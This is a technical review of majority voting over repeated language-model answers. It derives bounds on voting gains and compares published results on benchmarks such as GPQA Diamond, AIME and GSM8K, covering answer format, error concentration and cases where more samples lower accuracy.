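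If each answer to a question is right with probability q, a majority vote over three answers is right with probability 3q² − 2q³. The average of q² over the benchmark is 0.70, so the vote's average accuracy is 3 × 0.70 − 2T, where T is the average of q³. Sampling two answers per question gives a range for T but not its exact value.

For any number a, the product q(q − a)² is never negative, so its average, T − 2a × 0.70 + a² × 0.81, can't be negative either. Setting a to 0.70/0.81 gives the tightest lower limit, T ≥ 0.70²/0.81 = 0.605. The same argument applied to (1 − q)(q − b)² gives the upper limit, T ≤ 0.70 − 0.11²/0.19 = 0.636. Putting both limits into 2.10 − 2T gives a three-vote accuracy between 82.7% and 89.0%, so voting gains between 1.7 and 8.0 points.

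No calculation could narrow this range without more data, because each end corresponds to a possible benchmark:

- Three votes reach 89.0% if the model has an 86.4% chance on 93.7% of the questions and no chance on the rest.
- They reach only 82.7% if the model is always right on 54.9% of the questions and has a 57.9% chance on the others.

With unlimited votes, the benchmark that gained more from three votes would level off at 93.7%, while the other would reach 100%. The counts are therefore much more useful for predicting the effect of the next few votes than for predicting where the curve levels off.

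The guaranteed gain has a simple form. If D is the share of questions with one right answer and W the share with none, it equals

(D/2) × (D − 2W)/(D + 2W).

This is positive when D is more than twice W, the same rule as in the discussion of easy and hard questions. The example meets this condition because D is 220 questions and W is 80, but it would not if both answers were wrong on 120 questions. Liu also shows that voting among three answers can never raise or lower accuracy by more than D/2, so voting has little effect when two answers to the same question are almost always both right or both wrong.

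For five or more votes the calculation needs a computer, but the idea is similar. If a quadratic a + bq + cq² is at least as high as the vote's accuracy at every q between zero and one, its average is an upper limit on the benchmark's accuracy. The counts determine this average, and the program finds the quadratic that makes it lowest. For the lower limit, the program finds the highest average among quadratics that are never above the vote's accuracy. Liu proves that these limits are exact and that a benchmark with at most three different success probabilities can reach each of them.

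All of this treats the counts as exact. If the 1,000 questions are a sample from a larger set, the guaranteed gain of 1.7 points has a standard error of about 0.8 points. With 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, the standard error would be about 1.7 points, as large as the gain. To account for this, Liu finds all the combinations of the two averages that are statistically compatible with the counts and reports the worst case.

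### Guaranteed and observed gains

The experiments used two yes-or-no tasks. In QQP, the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. In QNLI, it decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Liu used development data to choose one setting for each task, then tested it on 6,144 new examples, asking the model about each one twice. Llama 3.1-8B did the QQP task, using only longer question pairs. Phi-4-mini did the QNLI task, with the wording chosen at random from eight versions on every call. Both models ran at an unusually high temperature of 2.

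| | QQP, Llama 3.1-8B | QNLI, Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 2,868 | 3,665 |
| One right | 2,310 | 1,770 |
| Both wrong | 966 | 709 |
| Single-sample accuracy | 65.5% | 74.1% |
| Guaranteed gain, taking the counts as exact | 1.68 points | 1.59 points |
| Guaranteed gain, allowing for sampling error | 0.70 points | 0.72 points |
| Observed gain on 1,024 examples | 3.22 points | 4.65 points |

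The guarantees held, but the actual gains from voting were many times larger. A gap is expected because the guarantees cover the worst-case mix of questions, and the real mix was evidently far from it.

The observed gains come from a third call on 1,024 of the examples. Three calls on each of these examples make 3,072 calls, which put the QQP gain between 1.70 and 4.75 points with 95% confidence. The two-call method took 12,288 calls to guarantee a gain of 0.70 points. For someone who only wants to know whether three votes help, asking three times looks more informative and takes fewer calls. The two-call method makes more sense when a log with two answers per question already exists, or when the goal is to predict the gain from five or nine votes.

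Varying the prompt wording on QNLI made the model's answers less repeatable, which left more room for voting to help, but it also made them less accurate. Phi-4-mini scored 84.28% with one call and a plain prompt, compared with 81.15% for three votes over varied prompts on the same 1,024 examples.

### Temperature and the size of the gain

A broader set of experiments covered three models at three temperatures on both tasks, with 8,192 examples per task and five answers per example. The table shows some of the 18 settings. Its third column is calculated from the accuracy and repeatability that Liu reports.

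| Model, task and temperature | Single-sample accuracy | Pairs with one right answer | Gain from five votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, QQP, 0.2 | 65.3% | 5.9% | −0.06 points |
| Llama 3.1-8B, QQP, 1.0 | 62.2% | 26.8% | +1.92 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, QQP, 2.0 | 60.2% | 36.9% | +2.57 |
| Phi-4-mini, QNLI, 2.0 | 80.2% | 15.2% | +1.98 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, QNLI, 0.2 | 80.7% | 3.8% | +0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QNLI, 0.2 | 84.2% | 0.6% | −0.03 |

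On QQP, raising Llama's temperature changed the effect of voting from a negligible loss to a gain of more than two and a half points. But five votes at a temperature of 2 scored only about 62.7%, lower than a single answer at 0.2. Voting can produce a larger gain simply because the single answers are worse.

Two calls per example work best when they show that larger votes aren't worth running. Qwen's two answers differed in correctness on only 51 of the 8,192 QNLI examples, which was enough to rule out a gain of more than about half a point from either three or five votes, at 95% confidence across all 18 settings.

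The test for a guaranteed gain was much less useful here. It requires pairs with one right answer to be more than twice as common as pairs with none. None of the 18 settings met that condition, yet five gained more than a point from three votes, so failing the test isn't a reason to expect no gain from voting.

Liu gets a single forecast instead of a range by assuming a shape for the distribution of success probabilities and choosing the version that matches the two measured averages. The better of the two shapes tested gives each question a difficulty Z drawn from a bell curve and sets q = Φ(η − γZ), where Φ converts the result into a probability and the counts determine η and γ. A Beta distribution could also be matched to the two averages. For the invented table of 1,000 questions, the matching Beta distribution has α of about 2.03 and β of about 0.48 and gives a three-vote accuracy of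 84.8%.

Across the 18 settings, the bell-curve forecast missed by an average of 0.21 points for three votes and 0.22 for five, with a largest error of about 1.1 points. The gains were also small. Judging by the reported gains, a forecast of no change would have missed by about 0.5 points for three votes and 0.7 for five. The bell-curve forecast used two of the five answers it was later checked against, so its errors on fresh answers would probably be somewhat larger. The other shape, which assumes as little as possible beyond the two averages, missed by 1.04 and 1.22 points, worse than predicting no change.

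Voting also reversed the ranking of two model settings on QNLI. With one answer each, Phi-4-mini at a temperature of 2 scored 0.86 points lower than Llama at a temperature of 0.2, but it scored 0.37 points higher with three votes and 1.04 points higher with five. Someone planning to use voting would have chosen the worse of the two if they had compared only single answers. However, Phi-4-mini at a temperature of 0.2 scored 83.0% with one answer, which was higher than either of the other two settings scored with five.

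### A free-response test

Liu also tried the method on GSM8K, where answers are numbers and the two-answer assumption fails. The lower limit still applies, but the upper limit doesn't, because a correct answer can win a plurality without a majority.

Qwen3-14B answered 496 problems nine times each. Its first two answers were both right on 441 problems, both wrong on 32 and split on 23. Since 23 is far less than twice 32, these counts do not guarantee a gain from majority voting. Even if the counts are treated as exact, a strict majority of three could score anywhere from 1.1 points lower to 2.2 points higher than a single answer. Allowing for sampling error, the accuracy of a strict majority of nine could be anywhere from 85.3% to 96.6%.

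Measured accuracy rose slightly, from 91.9% with one answer to 92.7% for a strict majority of nine and 93.3% for a plurality with random tie-breaks. The forecast range contained the measured result, but it included both gains and losses from voting because the model was too consistent. With so few split pairs, most of the uncertainty concerns the 32 problems it missed twice, and two wrong answers aren't enough to distinguish a problem it can never solve from one it solves 40% of the time.

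All of these forecasts, for coverage and for voting, also require independent samples. To test what happens when samples are not independent, Liu simulated a cache that returned each stored answer three times in a row on 128 problems. The first two answers then always matched, and the method predicted with complete confidence that voting would change nothing. Accuracy at larger vote counts differed from that prediction by up to 0.78 points.

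## Does answer format matter once the spread of wrong answers is known?

If we know how likely a model is to give each possible answer to a question, we can calculate how often the correct answer will win a vote of any size. The calculation needs only those probabilities and a rule for breaking ties. Once we have them for every question, knowing whether the model chose from lettered options or worked out a number unaided doesn't improve the prediction.

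For three votes or an unlimited number, the success probability and one measure of how concentrated the errors are would be enough to predict voting accuracy. In these cases, answer format can therefore affect voting only by changing one or both of these quantities.

Few researchers measure the spread of wrong answers, so answer format may still be useful as a stand-in. It would need to predict the gain from sampling more answers across real benchmarks, and to do so because of the format itself rather than other differences between multiple-choice and free-response benchmarks.

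### Six models on four benchmarks

Komiyama and colleagues ran six of their 11 models on all four benchmarks, of which only GPQA Diamond is multiple-choice. The table adds AIME 2024 to the results already given for these models. Each cell gives accuracy with one sample, the estimated limit of the vote, and the gain in percentage points.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
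|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 90.5 → 93.3 (+2.8) | 85.8 → 90.0 (+4.2) | 95.4 → 96.0 (+0.6) | 72.0 → 73.2 (+1.2) |
| MetaStone-S1-32B | 82.0 → 86.7 (+4.7) | 74.7 → 80.0 (+5.3) | 94.7 → 95.0 (+0.3) | 67.0 → 70.7 (+3.7) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78.0 → 90.0 (+12.0) | 74.4 → 90.0 (+15.6) | 92.8 → 96.0 (+3.2) | 64.2 → 72.2 (+8.0) |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 72.9 → 86.7 (+13.8) | 64.3 → 83.3 (+19.0) | 87.8 → 94.4 (+6.6) | 65.8 → 72.7 (+6.9) |
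| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 71.5 → 86.7 (+15.2) | 62.7 → 76.7 (+14.0) | 94.5 → 96.2 (+1.7) | 66.1 → 69.2 (+3.1) |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 71.6 → 86.7 (+15.1) | 60.0 → 73.3 (+13.3) | 93.8 → 95.6 (+1.8) | 58.4 → 62.6 (+4.2) |
| Average gain | +10.6 | +11.9 | +2.4 | +4.5 |

Neither answer format has consistently larger gains in points. The average gain on GPQA Diamond, which is multiple-choice, falls between those on the free-response benchmarks, and MATH-500 has the smallest of the four.

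MATH-500 has little room for improvement, so a fairer comparison uses the share of single-sample errors that voting removed. On average, voting removed 45% on AIME 2024, 39% on AIME 2025, 30% on MATH-500 and 13% on GPQA Diamond. For all six models, it removed a larger share on both AIME contests than on GPQA Diamond. The same was true of MATH-500 for every model except MetaStone.

Comparing the vote with a perfect scorer gives a similar result. In Komiyama and colleagues' five-answer test of GPT-OSS-20B, a random pick on AIME 2024 scored 79.2%, the vote 88.1% and a perfect scorer 91.3%, so voting achieved 74% of the possible improvement. It achieved 62% on AIME 2025 and 85% on MATH-500, but 13% on GPQA Diamond. The random picks on GPQA Diamond happened to score somewhat above the model's accuracy over the full pool of answers, and using that accuracy instead raises the 13% to 27%. Correct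 guesses also raise the perfect scorer's result on four-option questions, which accounts for some of the remaining difference.

These results support using format as a rough predictor, but they come from only one multiple-choice benchmark and two short contests. If the 30 problems of AIME 2025 are a sample from a larger set, GPT-OSS-20B's gain of 15.6 points has a standard error of about four points. Testing more models doesn't reduce this uncertainty much, because all the models answer the same problems.

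### Multiple-choice benchmarks that gain more

*Does Self-Consistency Improve the Recall of Encyclopedic Knowledge?* (Hoshino, Honda and Zhang, 2026) found the opposite pattern with different models and benchmarks. The researchers divided MMLU's 57 subjects into 18 that mostly need symbolic reasoning, such as physics and accounting, and 39 that mostly need recall of facts. They also used MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, and GSM8K, a set of free-response arithmetic problems.

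| Model | Questions | Format | One answer | 20 votes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | MMLU, reasoning | Multiple choice | 90.38% | 91.94% | +1.56 |
| GPT-4o | MMLU, knowledge | Multiple choice | 87.12% | 88.04% | +0.92 |
| GPT-4o | MedMCQA | Multiple choice | 76.76% | 77.41% | +0.65 |
| GPT-4o | GSM8K | Free response | 84.23% | 84.46% | +0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | MMLU, reasoning | Multiple choice | 84.41% | 85.57% | +1.16 |
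| GPT-4o-mini | MMLU, knowledge | Multiple choice | 80.56% | 81.74% | +1.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | MedMCQA | Multiple choice | 67.51% | 68.66% | +1.15 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GSM8K | Free response | 86.13% | 86.88% | +0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | MMLU, reasoning | Multiple choice | 82.66% | 87.13% | +4.47 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | MMLU, knowledge | Multiple choice | 79.29% | 81.65% | +2.36 |

Both GPT models gained least on GSM8K, the free-response benchmark. A lack of room for improvement doesn't explain this, because GPT-4o made more errors on GSM8K than on either part of MMLU.

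The GSM8K scores look odd, however, because GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini on grade-school arithmetic. The program that extracted the answers took the first valid one on the last line of each response, so it may sometimes have picked up the wrong number. Such an error would recur from sample to sample, so voting couldn't correct it. The baseline is also one fixed answer per question instead of an average over many samples, and GPT-4o's gain on GSM8K is three questions out of 1,319.

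Even without these results, gains on GSM8K would be hard to forecast from answer format. PaLM-540B gained 17.9 points on this benchmark in 2022, far more than most current models could gain on the same questions in the same format.

Voting can also produce large gains on multiple-choice questions. *Aviary* (2024) tested agents, which are language models that use tools over several steps, on questions about DNA sequences and scientific papers. Voting raised accuracy by about 20 points on both sets. Part of that gain probably came from dropping runs that failed or ended in "unsure" before counting the votes, but a language model without tools still gained about ten points, starting from a much lower accuracy.

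### Differences within one format

AIME and GPQA Diamond differ in subject as well as format. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) describes AIME as a test of symbolic and arithmetic reasoning and GPQA Diamond as a test of conceptual and factual reasoning. The difference in subject could affect the spread of wrong answers. A long calculation can go wrong at many points and end in many different numbers, while a model that has learned a false fact may repeat it in every sample.

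Hoshino and colleagues divided MMLU into reasoning and knowledge subjects, which offers a partial test because both groups use the same format. The gain from voting was nearly twice as large on reasoning subjects as on knowledge subjects for Qwen2.5-32B and 1.7 times as large for GPT-4o, but about equal on both for GPT-4o-mini. Their division is coarse, with business ethics classed as symbolic reasoning, and statistics and electrical engineering as recall, which probably hides some of the real difference.

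Free-response benchmarks show a similar contrast. When Oh and Lee sampled more responses, voting accuracy rose from 86.3% to 89.6% on GSM8K but only from 70.9% to 73.1% on TriviaQA, even though its initial error rate was about twice as high.

GPQA Diamond contains 86 physics, 93 chemistry and 19 biology questions. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 averaged 90.2% on the physics questions and 66.9% on the chemistry questions, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.2% and 56.1%. They suggest that many of the physics questions need several simple mathematical steps, while the chemistry and biology questions depend more on knowledge.

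Most of these models' errors on GPQA Diamond are therefore in chemistry, so the small voting gain may be due more to chemistry than to having four options. Komiyama and colleagues have released their stored answers, so this could be checked directly. Voting should remove a much larger share of the errors in physics than in chemistry if subject is the main cause, and similar shares if format is.

### Keeping the AIME problems and changing the errors

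Komiyama and colleagues published two models' success probabilities on each AIME 2025 problem. We can hold these probabilities fixed, imagine different distributions of wrong answers, and calculate how many problems a vote over unlimited samples would get right. This can separate the effect of the number of possible answers from the effect of how errors are spread among them.

To win a plurality vote, the correct answer needs more than half the samples if every wrong sample gives the same answer, and more than a quarter if the wrong samples are split evenly among the three wrong options of a four-option question.

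| | GPT-OSS-20B | Phi-4-reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 74.4% | 64.3% |
| Vote, all errors on one answer | 83.3% | 66.7% |
| Vote, errors spread evenly over three options | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Vote, actual free-response errors | 90.0% | 83.3% |

With four possible answers instead of a thousand, and errors spread evenly among the wrong ones, GPT-OSS-20B would get only one fewer problem right and Phi-4-reasoning would get one more. The extra problem is number 22, where 28% of Phi-4-reasoning's samples were correct. That would be enough to beat three equally common wrong answers, but the actual most common wrong answer appeared more often.

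Concentrating the errors on one option affects Phi-4 much more than GPT-OSS-20B. Phi-4 would gain 22.4 points if its errors were spread over three options, but 2.4 points if they were all on one. For GPT-OSS-20B, the difference is one problem, because it already answered 25 of the 30 problems correctly more than half the time.

So the small gains on GPQA Diamond can't be explained only by the limit that four options place on the spread of errors. If these AIME results are typical, an ideal four-option test would preserve most of the gain. The explanation must involve errors that are more concentrated than four options require, success probabilities that differ more between questions, or both.

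### What happens when the model sees options

The calculation holds the success probabilities fixed, but adding options to a question normally changes them. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time, a particular wrong answer 20% of the time, and every other answer rarely. With enough samples, voting will raise accuracy on this question from 30% to 100%.

Now suppose the question offers the correct answer, the common wrong one, and two wrong answers that the model gives 2% of the time each. If the model chooses among them in the same proportions as before, it will be right 30/54 of the time, or 56%. Voting still ends at 100%, but the gain falls from 70 points to 44 because the options exclude rare errors that voting would otherwise have to overcome.

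This may be one reason for smaller gains on multiple-choice questions, but it doesn't explain the low limits on GPQA Diamond. For each of the six models, a wrong answer was the most common one on at least 27% of the benchmark's questions, and removing rare answers can't make a wrong answer the most common.

Knowing the answer format can help a free-response vote. Every AIME answer is a whole number below 1,000, but Phi-4's most common answer was 60671 on problem 22 and 487/3 on problem 13. A program could discard such answers before counting. The correct answer to problem 22 would then win unless another permitted answer was more common.

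Several experiments have asked the same questions in different formats. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), six chatbots answered questions about one day's news with and without five answer options. Across 850 pairs, accuracy was 86.9% with options and between 70.2% and 71.1% without them, depending on the grader. If the chatbots had guessed at random among the options whenever they didn't know the answer, the options would have raised accuracy to only about 77%. The rest of the increase presumably came from recognising the right answer or eliminating wrong ones.

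Options can also make a question harder. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) removed the options from HiToM, a test of reasoning about what the characters in a story believe. Accuracy rose substantially for reasoning models, which had tended to look for justifications for the listed choices instead of working through the story. For Qwen3-8B without step-by-step reasoning, accuracy fell from 55.7% to 51.0%.

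Adding options has similarly mixed effects. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) compared five options with 11. On GSM8K problems, GPT-4o's accuracy changed by at most two points, which was not statistically significant. On bAbI, a set of short stories with simple questions, it changed by three to eight points, depending on how the options were written.

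*Turkish MMLU Pro* (2026) expanded 981 questions from five options to ten by adding borrowed options. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy dropped from 93.7% to 83.1%. Fewer lucky guesses would explain less than one point of that drop. Of the 115 questions the model got right with five options but wrong with ten, it chose a borrowed option on 102. Some of the borrowed options may have been defensible answers, and the ten-option version also shuffled the option order, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of the number of options alone.

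The effect on voting depends on whether repeated samples would choose the same borrowed option. If they did, doubling the number of options would have added a wrong answer that draws many votes, and voting would do worse. If they chose different ones, voting could still get many of the lost questions right. One answer per question isn't enough to tell which would happen.

None of these experiments reports the gain from voting in each format. No published study appears to compare the gains from sampling repeated answers to the same questions with and without options, or with four and ten options.

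### An experiment that would settle the question

Such a study would need questions that work in both formats. Many multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options, such as those asking "which of the following" is true. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), annotators rated whether questions from GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro were specific enough to answer without options and had only one correct answer. Questions that passed both checks would be suitable, especially those with short answers that a program can match. The rest could be AIME and MATH problems, with a model's own wrong answers as distractors.

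Each question would then appear in four versions:

- Free response.
- Four options, including the model's three most common wrong answers.
- Four options, including three wrong answers that the model rarely gives.
- Ten options, including the model's nine most common wrong answers.

The two four-option versions have the same format, but one should have much more attractive wrong answers than the other. Comparing their gains directly would be misleading, because the version with unattractive wrong answers would also have a higher single-sample accuracy. A better analysis would use half the samples to measure the success probability and the spread of errors on each question, then predict the vote on the other half. Format would matter in its own right only if including it made those predictions more accurate. With enough samples, including it shouldn't help, because the answer probabilities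 determine the result of the vote. The experiment would mainly show how much each change of format alters these probabilities, and how many samples it takes before knowing the format no longer improves the predictions.

A fifth version could let the model finish its reasoning before showing it the options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and found that multiple-choice scores were a good proxy for performance without options only under this condition. Comparing this version with the ordinary four-option version would show whether options change the voting gain by steering the reasoning or by restricting the final choice.

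This comparison is feasible. If the difference in gain between two versions of a question has a standard deviation of 30 points, the average difference has a standard error of 2.1 points with 198 questions and 0.9 points with 1,000. Sampling 100 answers to each of four versions of 1,000 questions would take 400,000 responses from one model. Komiyama and colleagues collected about 560,000 responses across their 11 models.

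### How much weight to give the format

The number of options sets only a minimum for the share of errors that fall on the most common wrong answer. The minimum is a third with four options, a ninth with ten, and close to zero for a free-response question.

These minimums are most useful when a researcher has only a few samples per question. They can rule out an estimate that implies errors more scattered than the format allows. They become redundant as more samples reveal the actual spread.

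When nobody has measured the spread of wrong answers, format is still worth considering alongside the subject and the model's starting accuracy. Across the six open reasoning models, voting removed about an eighth of the errors on GPQA Diamond and between 30% and 45% on the three mathematics benchmarks. These figures are a reasonable starting guess for similar models on similar tests, but a much weaker one for four-option mathematics or free-response chemistry, because the data don't show whether the difference comes from the answer format or the subject.

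## How often do extra samples hurt on real benchmarks?

Voting often lowers accuracy on individual questions, and on some benchmarks it does so on more than half of them while the benchmark's average accuracy rises. It lowers the average less often, and most of the reported drops are small or based on few questions.

### Most questions can lose while the average rises

Utkarsh Bahuguna measured both effects on GPQA Diamond in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*. Two small models without reasoning training answered each of the 198 questions 64 times at a temperature of 0.7. Bahuguna counted a question as harmed if a vote over the 64 answers was less accurate than a single answer.

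| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with one answer | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Accuracy with 64 votes | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions harmed | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

The averages rose because the losses were mostly smaller than the gains. On a question with four options, voting can lower accuracy by at most 50 points when it settles on a wrong answer, but can raise it by almost 75 when it settles on the right one.

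The high count of harmed questions follows almost automatically from the low accuracy. A vote over all 64 stored answers is either right or wrong, so a question is harmed whenever the vote is wrong and at least one of the 64 answers is right. The share of harmed questions is therefore coverage minus vote accuracy. Qwen's vote was right on 37% of the questions, and 64 attempts at a four-option question nearly always include the correct letter, so the harmed share could hardly have been much below 57%.

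A model that guessed evenly among the options on every question would do even worse on this measure. The option that leads by chance in a pool of 64 guesses would be wrong about 75% of the time. Nearly all the questions with a wrong leader would count as harmed, although voting on random guesses doesn't change accuracy on average. Llama's single-answer accuracy is barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so its 65.7% is weak evidence of real harm.

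The same subtraction, applied to measurements by Bay and Yearick and by Komiyama and colleagues, gives the harmed share for several models from earlier sections.

| Model and benchmark | Stored answers per question | Questions harmed | Change in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GPQA Diamond | 64 | 66% | +4.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA Diamond | 64 | 57% | +2.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500 | 256 | 43% | +18 |
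| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 10,000 | 13% | +10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2025 | 85 | 7% | +15.6 |

The 1B model lost accuracy on more than 40% of the problems and still had the largest average gain, so the number of harmed questions is a poor predictor of the average change. In another test on MATH-500, *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* reports that on 6.6% of the problems, the vote rejected a correct answer the model had produced.

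Bahuguna's study is more informative about average accuracy than about the number of questions harmed. Bahuguna formed the hypotheses on 47 of the questions, fixed the thresholds, and then tested them on the other 151. The share of questions harmed stayed similar on those 151, at 60.3% for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama. But Qwen's average accuracy on them didn't rise, going from 31.82% with one answer to 31.79% with 64 votes. All of Qwen's overall gain came from the other 47 questions, where the published figures imply a rise from about 42% to 53%. Those questions were easier for Qwen, so the gain from voting depended heavily on which part of the benchmark it answered.

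Chen and colleagues' explanation of curves that rise and then fall requires a mix of easy and hard questions. The study clearly had such a mix, but this was evidently not enough to produce a decline. Qwen's success rates varied about 25 times as much across questions as they would if every question were equally hard, yet its accuracy on the 151 questions changed by only half a point between one vote and 64, and the curve did not fall.

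Chemistry had the highest harmed share for both models. The difference from physics was large for Qwen (67% versus 50%) but negligible for Llama (69% versus 67%).

### Can a model's confidence show which questions to vote on?

Bahuguna calculated that using the answer key to choose the best of seven sample counts for each question would raise accuracy to 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. These ceilings are somewhat too high because Bahuguna used the same answers to choose the count and to measure the result. Corrected for that, the possible improvement over a single answer is probably 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama.

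Bahuguna then tested two gates, rules that decide how many samples to take without seeing the answer key. The agreement gate draws eight answers. If at least 75% of them match, it returns the most common one, and otherwise it votes over 64. The entropy gate draws four answers and averages the model's uncertainty over the tokens it generated. If the average is low, the gate returns the most common of the four answers, and otherwise it also votes over 64.

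Neither gate helped accuracy:

- The agreement gate scored 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, each about a tenth of a point below always voting over 64. It did save samples, using 40 per question for Qwen and 46 for Llama. None of the 22 versions that Bahuguna tried was meaningfully better than always voting.
- The entropy gate, tested on the 151 questions, scored 31.84% for Qwen, the same as one answer or 64 votes to within a tenth of a point. For Llama it scored 30.55%, against 30.46% for 64 votes. Bahuguna chose the threshold on the same questions, which should have flattered it.

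The agreement gate was probably never likely to raise accuracy. When six of eight answers match, a vote over 64 will almost always pick the same answer, and when they don't, the gate runs that vote anyway. To avoid harm, it would have to detect when most samples share a wrong answer, but agreement doesn't distinguish a shared wrong answer from a shared right one.

Agreement among a model's answers was a poor guide to whether the most common answer was correct. When at least three quarters of Qwen's answers to a question agreed, the most common answer was correct 52.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% at medium agreement and 33.9% at low agreement. Llama's most common answer was correct on only 28.6% of the questions where it agreed most, a lower share than at medium or low agreement. Bahuguna calls this failure unexplained.

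The entropy gate failed because it averaged entropy over the whole response. Qwen's responses had a mean length of 602 tokens, and only one token was the answer, so the average mostly measured how predictable the surrounding text was.

Bahuguna therefore sampled Qwen again and measured confidence at the answer itself, as the margin between the probability of the chosen letter and that of the best alternative. Even among samples that disagreed with the most common answer, the median odds in favor of the chosen letter were at least 780 million to one. Across the benchmark, correct answers had very large margins slightly more often than wrong ones (82.0% against 76.2%). There was no detectable difference within a single question, where a program must choose between conflicting answers. The reasoning may have already settled the answer by the time the model writes the letter. Bahuguna did not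 build a gate from the margin, so a cleverer rule might still extract useful information from it.

Bahuguna has revised the study twice. The first version attributed both failed gates to confidence not tracking correctness, but Bahuguna withdrew this as an explanation for both after the entropy problem came to light. The latest version slightly raises the ceilings for a perfect choice of sample count and recomputes the margin results on the correct set of samples. It also withdraws three verdicts about a method for estimating the best sample count from a few answers, because they did not hold up reliably in a rerun with 20 random seeds.

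Another correction was to break ties at random, as the paper described, instead of alphabetically, as the program had done. With this change, voting hurts Qwen on 109 to 113 of the 198 questions, compared with the published 112. None of the corrections changes the main result.

### Declines on free-response problems

Wrong answers can vary more on free-response questions than on multiple-choice ones, but they don't always. In *Extending Test-Time Scaling*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro three problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and voted over up to 30 responses. Average accuracy rose at first, then fell beyond about 15 responses.

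The fall in accuracy came from problem 3. The model answered 2 more often than 4, the correct answer, so its accuracy on that problem fell steadily as votes were added. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a systematic bias in the model's reasoning, which a larger vote amplifies. Accuracy on problems 1 and 5 rose and then levelled off.

With three problems and five trials of each, one trial changes the average by 6.7 points, so the position of the peak is very uncertain. The test was also stricter than an ordinary vote. A language model picked one response from those that gave the winning answer, and human experts marked it correct only if the whole argument was valid. In a separate comparison on five of the six olympiad problems, the method succeeded in 12 of 25 trials with 15 responses, against 8 of 25 with a single response. The example therefore shows that free-response accuracy can peak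 and then fall as responses are added, but it doesn't show that voting was a bad choice on this contest.

Yu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.1, as Chen and colleagues had done when they found their falling curves with GPT-3.5. Nobody has tested whether the low temperature contributed. A related method, which also makes likely responses likelier, can reduce the accuracy of a vote. In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) raised the probability of each whole response to the fourth power. The accuracy of an eight-sample vote fell in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by as much as 18.5 points. In the case they examined most closely, correct responses gained probability overall, but the leading wrong answer gained more. The number of samples stayed the same, so the drop came from changing the answer distribution.

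In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger free-response test on two very small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B, each in an ordinary and a compressed version. They compared a vote over five samples with the model's greedy answer on 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 from MATH-500. Across the eight combinations of model version and benchmark, voting changed 4% to 12.5% of answers from wrong to right and 3% to 10.5% from right to wrong. Accuracy rose by 1.5 to 7 points in seven combinations and fell from 12.5% to 9.5% in the other, the compressed Qwen on MATH-500.

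That fall is the net result of 14 answers changing from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen about 29% of the time. For models this weak, greedy answers may also be better than average samples, in which case part of the fall comes from sampling at a higher temperature and not from the vote.

The votes were also widely split. Averaged over both benchmarks, five samples from the compressed Qwen contained 4.2 different answers. Across the models, at least 80% of the spoiled answers lost to a wrong answer with no more than two of the five votes. More samples would probably correct some of these, but would make the olympiad problem worse.

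### When a scorer picks the answer

Best-of-n accuracy can fall with more samples even on questions where the correct answer is the most common. Each extra sample is another chance for the scoring model to overrate a wrong answer, and best-of-n selects that answer if its score is the highest.

An imperfect scorer doesn't always cause a decline, though. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) works out the accuracy of best-of-n when the scorer can only accept or reject. Let p be the share of samples that are correct, a the chance that the scorer accepts a wrong answer, and b the chance that it rejects a correct one. It then accepts a share A = (1 − p)a + p(1 − b) of all samples. If it accepts at least one of n candidates, the selected answer is correct with probability p(1 − b)/A. If it rejects them all, the program has to return a rejected answer. The overall accuracy is

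[1 − (1 − A)ⁿ] × p(1 − b)/A + (1 − A)ⁿ × pb/(1 − A).

Suppose 30% of samples are correct, and the scorer accepts 10% of the wrong answers and rejects 20% of the correct ones. Accuracy is 30% with one sample, 62% with four and 77% with 16. It then stops rising, because about 23% of the answers the scorer accepts are wrong. As long as the scorer is better than chance, accuracy in this model rises to a plateau and never falls. *Fixing the Broken Compass* (2025) describes a similar plateau in practice, with accuracy levelling off at about 30 samples while coverage kept rising.

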